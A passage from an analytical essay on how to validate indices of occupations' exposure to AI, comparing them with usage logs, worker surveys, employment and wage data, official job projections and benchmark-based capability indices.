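A Princeton economics thesis, *Your Job at Risk?* (2026), compared eight indices and found that some had little or no correlation with any of the others. A single factor did not describe the eight well. Errors in some indices correlated with errors in others, and the data pointed to two factors, as one would expect if families of indices share methods. The thesis rated β, the default measure of Eloundou and colleagues, as the most reliable of the eight. But reliability in such a model means closeness to what the indices have in common, so an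 index that others have copied or imitated will tend to rate well whether or not it is accurate.

Combining indices can still improve prediction. Lund and colleagues describe work by Frank and colleagues in which several indices together predicted unemployment risk better than any single one. The combination helped because the indices measured different things, which is a good reason not to call it a better measure of exposure.

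### Tracing an index's ancestry

An analyst can find most shared ingredients by tracing where each index came from, which often takes more than one step. For example, the Claude-fitted index of Mouchel and colleagues correlates at 0.85 with the 2023 scores across occupations. Both rate O\*NET tasks with the same four labels and the same requirement that AI halve the time. The newer index also takes its weights from data on Claude use, which Anthropic had filtered with the 2023 labels. GPT-4's 2023 judgments therefore affect the 2026 index in a way that an analyst would miss by checking only its rubric and raters. The version with equal weights doesn't use the filtered data, so it is the better one to compare with the 2023 scores.

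Before treating a correlation between two indices as evidence, an analyst should do the following for both:

1. Find out where the description of each job came from, including which part of O\*NET and which version. Two indices based on the same task list cannot check that list.
2. Read the rubric or prompt itself, and note any categories, thresholds or weights that it takes from an earlier index.
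3. List the raters. For language models, record the developer, any older model they build on, and whether their training came after the other index's publication.
4. Look for outside data that the makers used to filter, fit or calibrate the scores, and then trace that data in the same way.
5. Ask which choices the makers made after seeing how the indices compared, such as changing a prompt, dropping an index or picking which correlation to report.
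6. Calculate how well each index correlates with a measure of office work that contains nothing about AI. If that correlation is about as high as the one between the two indices, their agreement says little about AI.
7. Write down what result would have counted as disagreement. If every result would have been good news, leave the correlation out of the argument.

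## Checking exposure scores against actual use of AI

Two indices developed independently can still both be wrong about what happens at work. The obvious outside check is actual use of AI. If AI can halve the time a task takes, some of the people who do that task should by now be using AI for it. Researchers can measure use by reading the logs of an AI product or by asking workers, and the two methods give quite different results.

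### From conversations to an occupation score

An AI company's logs contain what people typed but usually not their occupations. To score an occupation, researchers have a language model match each conversation to a task or work activity in O\*NET. They then weight the matches and add them up for each occupation that includes that work.

In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analyzed 200,000 anonymized American conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from 2024. Half were a random sample. The other half had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the user, which the researchers used to check whether the help had worked. They had GPT-4o compare each conversation with O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, which are broader than its detailed activities and tasks. They avoided tasks because they did not know the users' occupations. A question about code could come from a data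 scientist or a web developer, and O\*NET lists different programming tasks for each.

GPT-4o classified every conversation twice, once by the activities the user was trying to do and once by those the AI performed. When someone asks how to print a document, for example, the user is trying to operate office equipment and Copilot is teaching someone to use equipment. In 40 percent of conversations, the two classifications had no activity in common.

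An activity counts toward an occupation's score only if it makes up at least 0.05 percent of the activity in the sample. For each one that does, the formula multiplies its weight in the occupation (w), the rate at which conversations about it complete the user's task (c), and the share of those conversations in which the AI could handle at least a moderate part of the activity (s):

score = Σ w × c × s

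Suppose an office job is 50 percent gathering information (c = 0.9, s = 0.4), 30 percent preparing reports (c = 0.8, s = 0.5) and 20 percent moving equipment, which almost nobody asks Copilot about. The score is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.30. The published score is the average of two versions, one based on users' goals and one based on the AI's actions.

Tomlinson and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.05 percent because it left the fewest occupations with all or none of their work above it. Changing the threshold barely affects the order of occupations, but it greatly changes how many workers appear to have, for example, half their work covered. The researchers therefore recommend using the scores only to compare occupations. The British panel of nine models similarly led its makers to use ranks.

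The Microsoft score correlates with the 2023 scores of Eloundou and colleagues at 0.73 across occupations and 0.91 across broad occupational groups. It does not use their labels, so this is better evidence than most correlations between indices. The two scores are still not fully independent, since both rely on O\*NET and on OpenAI's models. The divide between office and manual work also raises the correlation for broad groups.

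### Where the 2023 labels enter Anthropic's measure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, built Anthropic's measure, observed exposure. An O\*NET task counts as covered if records of Claude use from August and November 2025 show enough work-related use for that task. Tasks that Claude carries out automatically get full weight, and tasks people do with its help get half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. Computer programmers score highest, at 75 percent, ahead of customer service representatives, and data entry keyers score 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in occupations that score zero.

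A task also counts only if its 2023 label is something other than E0 (no exposure), so agreement between the two measures is partly circular. One of Anthropic's figures avoids this filter. Tasks labeled E0 account for only 3 percent of all recorded Claude use, although GPT-4 gave that label to roughly half of O\*NET's tasks. This supports the E0 labels as a group, but the figure may slightly overstate their accuracy, because a classifier that sees only text will tend to match conversations to tasks that sound like writing or reading.

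Because of the filter, however, the finished observed exposure score can show that the 2023 labels were too generous but never that they were too strict. Anthropic charts the two measures together. In computer and mathematical jobs, language models could in theory help with 94 percent of the work, and Claude covers 33 percent. Anthropic interprets the gap as room for growth. Some of it may be, but the filter would have prevented the chart from showing a large gap in the other direction.

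Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that the measure requires many judgment calls, such as how much use is enough and how much extra weight to give automation. They found that the ranking of jobs barely changes when they change those choices, but every version they tried used records from the same product.

### Who is on the platform

Using one product's records is a problem because the number of conversations about a kind of work depends on who uses that product. Suppose 100,000 editors and 100,000 paralegals each average ten conversations a week with some AI product. Six in ten editors use product X, but only one in ten paralegals does, because law firms pay for a legal tool instead.

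| | Editors | Paralegals |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| AI conversations per worker per week | 10 | 10 |
| Share of workers who use product X | 60% | 10% |
| Weekly conversations in X's logs | 600,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of X's logs | 86% | 14% |

A score based on X's logs makes editors look six times as exposed as paralegals, though the two groups use AI equally. Collecting more conversations from X would make the score more precise but would not correct this error.

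Use of AI on real platforms is at least this uneven across occupations. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?*, a companion to their factor analysis of exposure indices, that computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4 percent of American employment but 32 percent of conversations on Claude's consumer service. Their share is 52 percent in the enterprise channel, through which companies connect their own software to Claude. Food preparation workers make up 8.8 percent of employment but 0.7 percent of consumer conversations.

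To see whether this matters for research, Yin and Ogut ran the same employment regression with each of ten exposure scores, including the consumer and enterprise logs at several dates, Copilot's scores, and versions of Massenkoff and McCrory's measure. Using 13.1 million records from the American Community Survey for 2015 to 2024, they compared how employment changed after 2022 in more and less exposed occupations. Higher exposure went with slightly lower employment under every score, but the largest effect was 1.9 times the smallest, excluding two scores that Yin and Ogut had reweighted. The smallest and largest effects both came from records of the same consumer service. One standard deviation more exposure went with 0.12 percentage points less employment using the December 2024 records and 0.22 points less using those from February 2026.

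That rise comes from changes in the logs rather than a growing effect of AI, because the regression covers the same workers and the same years both times. The logs changed partly because Anthropic had launched a coding tool in between and many programmers had started using it. When Yin and Ogut applied Massenkoff and McCrory's formula to each release, the estimate instead fell over the same fourteen months, from 0.11 to 0.08 points.

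Yin and Ogut also used that formula to compare Claude's two channels. In all three releases they could compare, the consumer logs gave a negative employment effect and the enterprise logs gave a positive one. They attribute the reversal to who uses each channel, since both channels run on the same models and the same classifier sorts the conversations. I find the reversal less striking than it sounds, because none of the three positive estimates is distinguishable from zero, and the raw enterprise shares, without the formula, gave clearly negative estimates of about 0.15 points. Companies also use the enterprise channel for different tasks, so the same occupation can look different in each channel. The safer reading is that a researcher with consumer logs would report a small job loss and one with enterprise logs might report no effect.

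None of these figures is a good estimate of AI's effect on employment. For six of the ten scores, employment trends in the more and less exposed occupations already differed before 2022.

### Can reweighting fix it?

Yin and Ogut propose a correction that divides an occupation's share of conversations by its share of employment to measure how overrepresented it is, then divides its exposure score by that ratio. In the invented example, the ratio is 86 ÷ 50 = 1.72 for editors and 14 ÷ 50 = 0.28 for paralegals. Dividing each group's share of the logs by its ratio gives the correct 50 percent for both.

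On real data, the correction shrank the employment effect for Massenkoff and McCrory's measure by 93 percent, from 0.139 points to 0.010, which is indistinguishable from zero. It shrank the effect for Copilot's scores by 42 percent, from 0.191 to 0.110. Yin and Ogut expected a smaller correction for Copilot because its users resemble the workforce more closely. They suggest reporting the raw and corrected estimates as the two ends of a range.

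The correction cannot distinguish a difference in presence from a difference in use. If all the editors and paralegals in the example used X and no other product, but editors had six conversations a week and paralegals had one, X's logs would look the same as before, with 600,000 conversations from editors and 100,000 from paralegals. The correction would again give 50 percent each, but this time it would remove a real sixfold difference in use.

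Yin and Ogut acknowledge that for a score made only of conversation shares, the correction leaves only the size of each occupation. Applied to Massenkoff and McCrory's measure, it moves customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers to the top and drops statistical assistants 340 places. Cashiers seem unlikely to be among the workers most exposed to language models, but they are a very large occupation that rarely appears in Claude's logs. The 42 to 93 percent is therefore better read as the part of each estimate that depends on how often occupations appear in the logs, whatever the reason, than as the size of an error.

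The correction would work if researchers knew how many people in each occupation use any AI product. Usage logs can't provide that number because they only cover people who use a particular product.

### Asking workers instead

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) measures workers' use of generative AI through a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. The survey ran in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026 and covered about 13,900 workers in all. Because nobody can answer questions about thousands of tasks, it first asked respondents to give their occupation in their own words, then showed them the ten work activities that O\*NET rates as most important for that occupation. Respondents ticked the activities they do, 4.7 on average, and then the ones they regularly use generative AI for.

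By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, according to a survey by Bick and colleagues. They treat their figures as a lower bound because some workers probably use it without noticing, for instance when a word processor suggests the next phrase. The sample comes from a commercial panel of people who take online surveys, which may attract those who are comfortable with new software. Weighting the answers to match official employment statistics corrects for age, schooling and occupation, but not for comfort with software.

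Bick and colleagues then checked how much of the difference in use between occupations, and between work activities, each exposure score accounts for.

| Exposure score | Variation explained across occupations | Across work activities |
|---|---|---|
| AIOE (Felten and colleagues) | 53% | – |
| γ, full credit for added software | 50% | 44% |
| β, half credit | 40% | 34% |
| Webb's patent score | 23% | – |
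| α, chatbot alone | 5% | 7% |

Sampling error cannot explain much of the remaining variation. The occupations' figures correlate at about 0.82 from one round to another, so the average of four rounds should have a reliability of roughly 4 × 0.82 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.82) = 0.95. A perfect predictor could therefore have explained nearly all the variation.

α was meant to be the cautious measure, but it barely predicts who uses AI. Human raters and GPT-4 also disagreed most about its labels, so it may be mostly noise. It may also be out of date, because current chatbots come with many of the tools that were only hypothetical when γ was defined. The AIOE predicts use best, though its 2021 version mostly concerns things like image recognition and strategy games. This suggests that it works by identifying office jobs, and the index that Ogut and Yin built without any information about AI might do just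 as well. Anyone could check this using the figures that Bick and colleagues have published. Webb's score predicts who uses generative AI better than its near-zero correlations with other indices would suggest, so it cannot be pure noise.

These percentages concern averages. Among individual workers, γ explains 8 percent of the variation in whether they use AI, and even their exact occupation explains only 18 percent. A state agency that picks occupations by exposure score will therefore include many people who have never used AI and leave out many who use it daily.

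### Why surveys and logs disagree

Bick and colleagues also calculated the share of AI use that goes to each of the 332 activities in their survey and compared these shares with those in logs from ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. The survey shares correlate at 0.11 with ChatGPT's, 0.34 with Claude's and 0.10 with Copilot's. Correlations between the logs are also weak, ranging from 0.08 to 0.38.

Much of the disagreement comes from a handful of activities. In OpenAI's data, 15 percent of messages fall under "Edit written materials or documents," but only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that activity. Far more people edit at work, but O\*NET puts a lawyer's editing under drafting legal documents and a scientist's under preparing research reports. A classifier given a paragraph and a request to tighten it, but not the user's occupation, picks the generic label. The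 ten largest activities make up 46 to 61 percent of use in the logs and 22 percent in the survey. Rank correlations between the survey and the logs are less sensitive to a few very large categories, and they are higher, at 0.35 to 0.57.

The mislabeling carries over to occupation scores. If the lawyer's request is labeled as editing, it raises the score of editors and not the score of lawyers. This affects Microsoft's method less, because an activity counts for every occupation that does it once its popularity passes the 0.05 percent threshold.

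Surveys of workers can also miss automated uses of AI. Data entry keyers are among the most exposed workers by Anthropic's measure, with 67 percent of their work covered, but only 27 percent of them told Bick and colleagues that they use AI. Both figures could be right because they measure different things. If a company connects Claude to its scanned invoices, the logs will record automated data entry even though no keyer is using AI. Neither dataset includes keyers who have lost their jobs.

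### What low use of an exposed task means

Medical secretaries' γ score predicts that 61 percent of them use AI, but only 17 percent of those surveyed do. Use is also far below the prediction among receptionists (8 percent against 54), bank tellers and customer service representatives. It is above the prediction among special education teachers (71 percent against 39) and construction equipment operators (61 percent against 20). Some of these gaps may be due to chance, because Bick and colleagues kept any occupation with at least 20 respondents, and an estimate of 61 percent from 20 people has a standard error of 11 points.

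The medical secretaries' score could be wrong. Perhaps they spend most of their day on phone calls and the clinic's own booking system, where a language model would not halve the time. Bick and colleagues suggest two other explanations, both obstacles that a worker weighs against the time saved. One is specific to the task, such as a rule against putting patients' records into a chatbot, and the other to the person, such as a lack of practice. Either can keep use low for years and then disappear once the clinic buys an approved tool or the staff learn to use AI. Workers may also know that AI would save them time but avoid it because they distrust it or fear for their jobs. And, as with data entry, software may already be doing the work without them.

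The survey offers some evidence for slow adoption. The activity a person is doing explains only 11 percent of the variation in whether they use AI for it, while adding who the person is raises the figure to 44 percent. In about three-quarters of the activities, at least a tenth of workers use AI, whereas hardly anyone would if the scores were wrong because AI is no help with those tasks. Among AI users with similar jobs, those who had started six months or more before the survey used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, which is consistent with people learning to use AI in one part of the job and applying that to others. But as Bick and colleagues note, the difference may arise because enthusiasts started earlier.

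High use of AI for a task doesn't confirm a high exposure score. The 2023 rubric counts a task as exposed only if AI could halve the time it takes, but many people would use a tool that saves them a tenth of that time.

Two experiments would separate most of the explanations. In a timed trial, researchers would randomly assign medical secretaries to do real tasks from their jobs with or without a current AI tool, and measure time and quality. In a rollout, they would give randomly chosen clinics an approved tool, training and clear permission to use it, then track use for a year.

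| Reason for low use | Timed trial | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| The score is wrong | Little time saved | Use stays low |
| Adoption is slow | Much time saved | Use rises |
| Workers prefer not to | Much time saved | Use stays low |
| Software already does the work | Much time saved | Use stays low, with little of the task left to do |

If the trial succeeds but the rollout fails, researchers would still have to ask the secretaries why, because the data would look the same whether they feared being blamed for an error or disliked the tool.

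A cheaper first step would be for the survey to also ask people who do an exposed task without AI whether their employer allows it and whether they have ever tried it for that task. If many had tried it and given up, that would suggest the score is wrong, while if many had never tried it, that would suggest slow adoption. Anthropic (2026) has begun linking a survey to usage records, but it surveys people who use Claude, and most of the people who could explain low use don't use Claude.

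## Checking exposure scores against jobs and wages

Even if logs and surveys agreed on who uses AI, an agency with a retraining budget would still want to know whether workers in high-scoring occupations later lose jobs or pay. Employment and wage records therefore provide a second outside check on exposure scores. Governments already collect these records by occupation, so the comparison is easy to run, but the results are hard to interpret because interest rates, the pandemic and much else changed jobs and pay in the same years.

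### What a difference-in-differences comparison estimates

Researchers usually make this comparison with difference-in-differences, as Yin and colleagues did. If employment falls by 5 percent in high-scoring occupations and grows by 5 percent in low-scoring ones, the estimate is −10 percentage points. To read it as the effect of AI, a researcher has to assume that employment in both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether employment in the two groups moved together in earlier years.

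The researcher also has to assume that AI did not change employment in the low-scoring group. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 workers, and 50 people move from high-scoring occupations to low-scoring ones. The estimate is again −10 points, though everyone still has a job. If AI instead removed 50 jobs from each group, the estimate would be zero. The estimate measures the difference in employment change between the two groups, which can be very different from the number of jobs AI removed.

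### One regression, two conclusions

A researcher who finds a gap of −10 can conclude that the score is valid only by assuming that AI is displacing workers, and can conclude that AI is displacing workers only by assuming that the score identifies the exposed occupations. The correlation cannot prove either claim without separate evidence for the other.

In a simplified case with one rival cause, the gap has two parts:

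gap = (difference in AI exposure × effect of AI) + (difference in office work × effect of other shocks to office work)

Suppose the two groups differ by 0.5 in AI exposure and by 0.5 in office work. An AI effect of −20 with no other shock gives a gap of −10. So does an AI effect of zero with a shock of −20 to office work, for example because higher interest rates stopped companies from hiring office staff. The regression estimates only the gap, so the researcher can't use it to separate the AI effect from the office-work shock.

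A correlation between exposure scores and changes in employment is evidence that something unusual has happened to high-scoring occupations, but it cannot distinguish the effect of AI from that of another cause affecting the same occupations. A null result is just as ambiguous, because the score may be poor or AI may not have changed employment yet.

Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, had language models estimate how much of each O\*NET task AI could do at five stages of its development. They compared the rise in each occupation's score with changes in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, between the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25. Larger rises were associated with lower employment and higher unemployment. Dominski and Lee take this as a sign that AI is changing the labor market. Lund and colleagues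 cite the same regression as early evidence that exposure scores predict real outcomes, so the two claims do not have independent support.

The size of the result is also a reason for caution. According to Lund and colleagues, a 10-point rise in exposure went with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. The score for customer service representatives rises by about 30 points between early chatbots and reasoning models. Taken literally, these figures imply a relative fall in employment of 17 to 26 percentage points in one of the country's largest occupations.

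Separate evidence can avoid the circularity of using exposure scores to estimate AI's effect on jobs and then using those estimates to validate the scores. A timed trial could test a score without employment data, and a randomized rollout could measure AI's effect on jobs without relying on scores.

### Twelve scores and unemployment claims

Employment in an occupation can grow while many of its workers lose their jobs. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) therefore uses states' unemployment insurance records from 2010 to 2020 to calculate unemployment risk, the chance that a worker in a given occupation group, state and month was receiving benefits. In Nebraska's computer and mathematical jobs, employment and unemployment risk rose together.

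One study tested twelve scores, including measures of routine work, an automation score by Arntz and colleagues, Webb's patent scores and the 2023 scores of Eloundou and colleagues. On average, one score explained 11 percent of the variation in another. The best single score explained 10.7 percent of the variation in unemployment risk, and all twelve together explained 29.8 percent. A model with controls for education, skills, state, year and month explained 57.4 percent, and adding the scores raised that to 75.5 percent.

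Frank, Ahn and Moro combined the scores with LASSO, a form of regression that gives each score a weight and shrinks unhelpful weights to zero. Some of the weights were:

| Score | Scores only | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Automation (Arntz and colleagues) | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Robots (Webb) | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| AI patents (Webb) | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Language models (Eloundou and colleagues) | −0.16 | −0.04 |

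The scores for computer use, general automation and robots account for most of the model's predictive power. The score for language models has a negative weight, so higher exposure was associated with lower unemployment risk after controlling for the other scores. Language models cannot have caused this, because hardly any workplace used them before 2020. The score is probably higher for office workers, who seldom claim benefits.

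Frank, Ahn and Moro conclude that relying on one score will mislead, and their evidence for that is good. Their reading of the 18 points as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment is more doubtful. Their model controls for skills but has no separate term for each occupation group, so the scores may partly just identify which group a worker belongs to, and construction workers claim benefits more often than lawyers whatever happens to technology. The records also cover only about 22 broad groups, which twelve scores can fit rather easily. In an ordinary regression, twelve columns of random numbers would on average explain 12 ÷ 21 = 57 percent of the variation among 22 group averages.

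Weights fitted to an outcome need to be tested on new data. Frank, Ahn and Moro used cross-validation, which means fitting the model on nine-tenths of the data, predicting the remaining tenth, and repeating this for each tenth. The gain remained. But if they divided the records at random, the training data usually included the same occupation group in the same state a month earlier or later. The model could then predict well by learning which groups claim benefits most.

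Their own results suggest the weights would not hold in later years. Computer use predicted unemployment risk more and more strongly until 2016, then less strongly, and in 2020 the relationship turned negative. A harder test would fit the weights on 2010 to 2016 and predict 2017 to 2020, or leave out whole occupation groups. An agency should also check whether the combination predicts better than last year's unemployment risk for the same occupation and state, which requires no exposure score.

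### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which follows millions of American workers through payroll records from the company ADP. It sorts their occupations into fifths by the β scores that GPT-4 produced in 2023. The November 2025 version reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to the least exposed, after controlling for shocks to their employers. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady.

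Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), a revision with the same title, extended the data to June 2026 and reported a gap of 19 percent. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by 10 percent in the other three, which gives a gap of 1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.19. This calculation uses no controls, so the result is not directly comparable with the earlier 16 percent. On the new measure, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025.

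The gap comes from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs at a higher rate. It remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded computer occupations or technology firms. They then compared occupations that were alike in other ways. The table shows the difference in employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

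| Held constant across occupations | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Holding education constant halves the gap, and with all three controls the gap is no longer distinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may do best at what people learn from textbooks. If so, controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect, and −18 is the better estimate. They also suggest that graduates may have suffered a separate shock, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, which would make −9 the better estimate. The gap is harder to explain by education alone because, among occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, the most exposed also shrank while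 the least exposed grew.

The result also holds with five other exposure measures. This is weaker support than it seems, because three of the five come from Felten and colleagues, and all five broadly separate office work from manual work.

Experienced workers serve as a placebo group. A shock to whole occupations should have reduced their employment too, but their employment did not fall. However, a general slowdown in hiring, whatever its cause, would mostly hurt people looking for their first job.

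The strongest evidence for AI as a cause comes from Anthropic's records of whether people hand Claude a whole task (automation) or work through it with Claude's help (augmentation). Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation by which an occupation's use leaned more toward automation. Augmentation showed no such link. Interest rates and remote work do not obviously explain this difference. However, the regression does not control for education, which would be easy to add.

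Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in ADP's payroll data. It was 2 points, indistinguishable from zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The size of the ADP gap may be specific to the company's clients, which tend to be larger firms with more exposed jobs. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have estimated a causal effect, and they warn against applying the size of the gap to the whole economy.

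### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

The November 2025 version reported that exposure had not meaningfully predicted young workers' employment before language models. But the 2026 version, with data back to 2018, shows that employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed until mid-2020, fell back to its old level by November 2022, and then fell about 17 points further. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the decline were just a pandemic boom wearing off, it would have stopped at the old level.

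The estimate depends heavily on what would otherwise have happened. The fall of 13 points from mid-2020 to November 2022 was about 0.45 points a month. At that rate, the 43 months to June 2026 would have brought another 19 points, roughly what happened. There is no good reason to expect a rebound from the pandemic to continue for six years. But if the earlier fall had a longer-lasting cause, such as a shift in how companies hire, ChatGPT's release may have made little difference.

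*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) extends the unemployment records to October 2025. Workers in highly exposed occupation groups usually have a lower unemployment risk than others, but this advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, after which their risk leveled off. In about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, graduates from 2021 onward also entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier cohorts, and this gap appeared before ChatGPT's release.

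Frank and colleagues then let unemployment risk in more exposed groups respond differently to the Federal Reserve's interest rate, which began rising in March 2022. The extra effect of exposure after ChatGPT's launch, which was large and highly significant without this change, disappeared.

Both teams' tests of interest rates have weaknesses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates before 2020, which mostly reflects industries that make goods and may miss the effect of higher rates on software or finance. Frank and colleagues used a single national interest rate, which rose just as AI was spreading, so an effect of AI could easily appear in their regression as an effect of interest rates. Rates have since fallen while the gap for young workers kept widening, which counts against interest rates as the whole explanation. Unemployment claims also miss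 many new graduates, who often do not qualify for benefits.

The double-use problem also applies to the skeptics. Frank and colleagues use the 2023 scores to decide which jobs AI should have affected. If those scores mostly identify office work, the early decline shows that office work weakened in 2022, and AI could still have harmed particular jobs later.

### Pay, and studies that find little effect

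Pay is a weaker test of exposure scores than employment because exposure could, in theory, raise or lower it. If AI takes over the simple parts of a job, the remaining work needs more expertise, and pay may rise even as the number of jobs falls. If it takes over the expert parts, pay may fall. A valid score could therefore correlate with wages in either direction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs, though their records leave out bonuses and shares. Frank, Ahn and Moro found that differences in skill requirements explain nearly all of the link between exposure scores and annual wages.

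Several studies find little effect on jobs or pay. Anthropic compared unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to unemployment among workers with none, and found no clear change in the gap since ChatGPT's release. Its test could detect a difference of about one percentage point. It did find that young workers started jobs in exposed occupations 14 percent less often than in 2022, a barely significant result.

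Frank and colleagues also cite Danish surveys and official records, which show near-universal chatbot use in workplaces that support it and no measurable effect on earnings. An American survey linked to official records found slightly higher wages in occupations that use generative AI more, and no fall in employment or job openings. These studies measure use directly, so they do not depend on an exposure score being right.

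They contradict the payroll findings less than it may seem. In the ADP data, total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 percent from November 2022 to June 2026, compared with 6 percent overall. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, so a steep fall among them barely changes the total. An index that predicted large job losses across whole occupations would so far have been wrong.

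### Official job projections as a criterion

Since job losses are hard to find, Anthropic also compared its observed exposure measure with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projections of each occupation's growth from 2024 to 2034. For every 10 points of exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. Anthropic calls this "some validation," because labor market analysts made the projections independently. The 2023 β score alone showed no such relationship.

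The projections already reflect those analysts' expectations about AI. In its article on the 2024–34 figures, BLS says AI should limit demand for customer service representatives, whose employment it expects to fall by 5.5 percent, and for claims adjusters, whose employment it expects to fall by 5.1 percent. Customer service representatives have the second-highest score on Anthropic's measure and hold 2.8 million jobs, so they strongly influence a regression weighted by employment. Part of the agreement between the measure and the projections therefore reflects shared expectations about which jobs AI will affect.

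Published exposure scores have also influenced BLS analysts. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) describes how BLS examines occupations one at a time and adjusts a projection only when the evidence for an effect is clear. Its sources for occupations that AI might affect include a paper by Felten, Raj and Seamans, whose method produced the AIOE. In the latest round, staff used estimates of AI exposure to choose which occupations to research first, according to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. Analysts did not simply copy the scores into the projections, but the projections are still not a fully independent check on an exposure index.

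The mismatch between β and the projections is not evidence against β, because a score can be right about exposure and still be unrelated to job growth. For example, BLS expects computer and mathematical occupations, which are among the most exposed, to grow by 10.1 percent because it thinks demand for AI systems will outweigh the labor they save. For Anthropic's measure, the comparison is also affected by who uses Claude. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the measure to match the workforce, 45 percent of its link with the projections disappeared, though their correction can also remove real differences in use.

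Projections are a poor substitute for outcomes. Anthropic notes in its own report that past government forecasts added little to a straight-line extrapolation of earlier trends. BLS assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. It says in *Employment Projections* (2026) that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster, the case that worries policymakers most.

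Anthropic could run two easy checks. It could drop the occupations for which BLS gives AI as a reason for its projection and see whether observed exposure still predicts the projections for the rest. It could also compare observed exposure with projections that BLS published before 2022. If the measure predicts those equally well, it is probably tracking the long decline of clerical work.

### What a stronger test looks like

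An index maker can do much better than one correlation. Four kinds of evidence would help.

An index maker can register its predictions in advance by publishing the exact scores, the outcome to be measured, the date and the result that would count as failure. Anthropic did part of this by publishing its measure before large effects appeared, but it did not commit to an effect size or a date. The outcome also needs to be fixed in advance, as the changing headline figures for young workers show.

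A score of occupations' exposure to language models should not predict how their employment and wages diverged from 2015 to 2019, before the models were widely used. If it does, it is picking up differences that predate the models' effects. Researchers can also test whether the score predicts outcomes for workers whom AI should not yet affect.

Suppose a state government gives an AI tool to a random half of its agencies and counts staff two years later.

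| Change in staff | Agencies with the tool | Agencies without it |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring occupations | −6% | −4% |
| Low-scoring occupations | −1% | −1% |

The gap is 5 points in agencies with the tool and 3 points in agencies without it, so the tool accounts for only 2 of the 5 points. Random assignment establishes the effect of AI without using the score, so the result can be used to test the score. The score passes because the tool eliminated jobs only where the score was high.

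Researchers can sometimes use a difference in rules instead of a lottery. If one state lets courts use automated transcripts from a fixed date and its neighbor does not, they can compare court reporters in the two states. Voluntary adoption is weaker evidence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the steepest fall among exposed young workers, about 19 percent, in the states that use Claude most, but those states may differ in other ways, such as the size of their technology industries.

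An exposure score should predict jobs and wages better than plain measures of cognitive work, such as the share of workers with degrees or Ogut and Yin's index of office work, which contains nothing about AI. The index maker should include these measures in the same registered test. If the score does not beat them, an agency learns no more about AI from it than from a table of education levels.

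## Checking composite scores of AI capability

Every exposure score depends on a judgment about what AI can do, so people who think a score is out of date often cite a capability index, as Lund and colleagues did with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index combines results from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Its makers can average the results or fit a statistical model that estimates an underlying ability.

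### A weighted average of nine tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an average called the Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index has been in use since November 2026 and has nine parts in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Test | What a model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce files for business projects that last several weeks | 15% |
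| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows in simulated office apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Complete scientific tasks on the command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 | Solve hard physics problems | 10% |
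| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts (10%) without making them up (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

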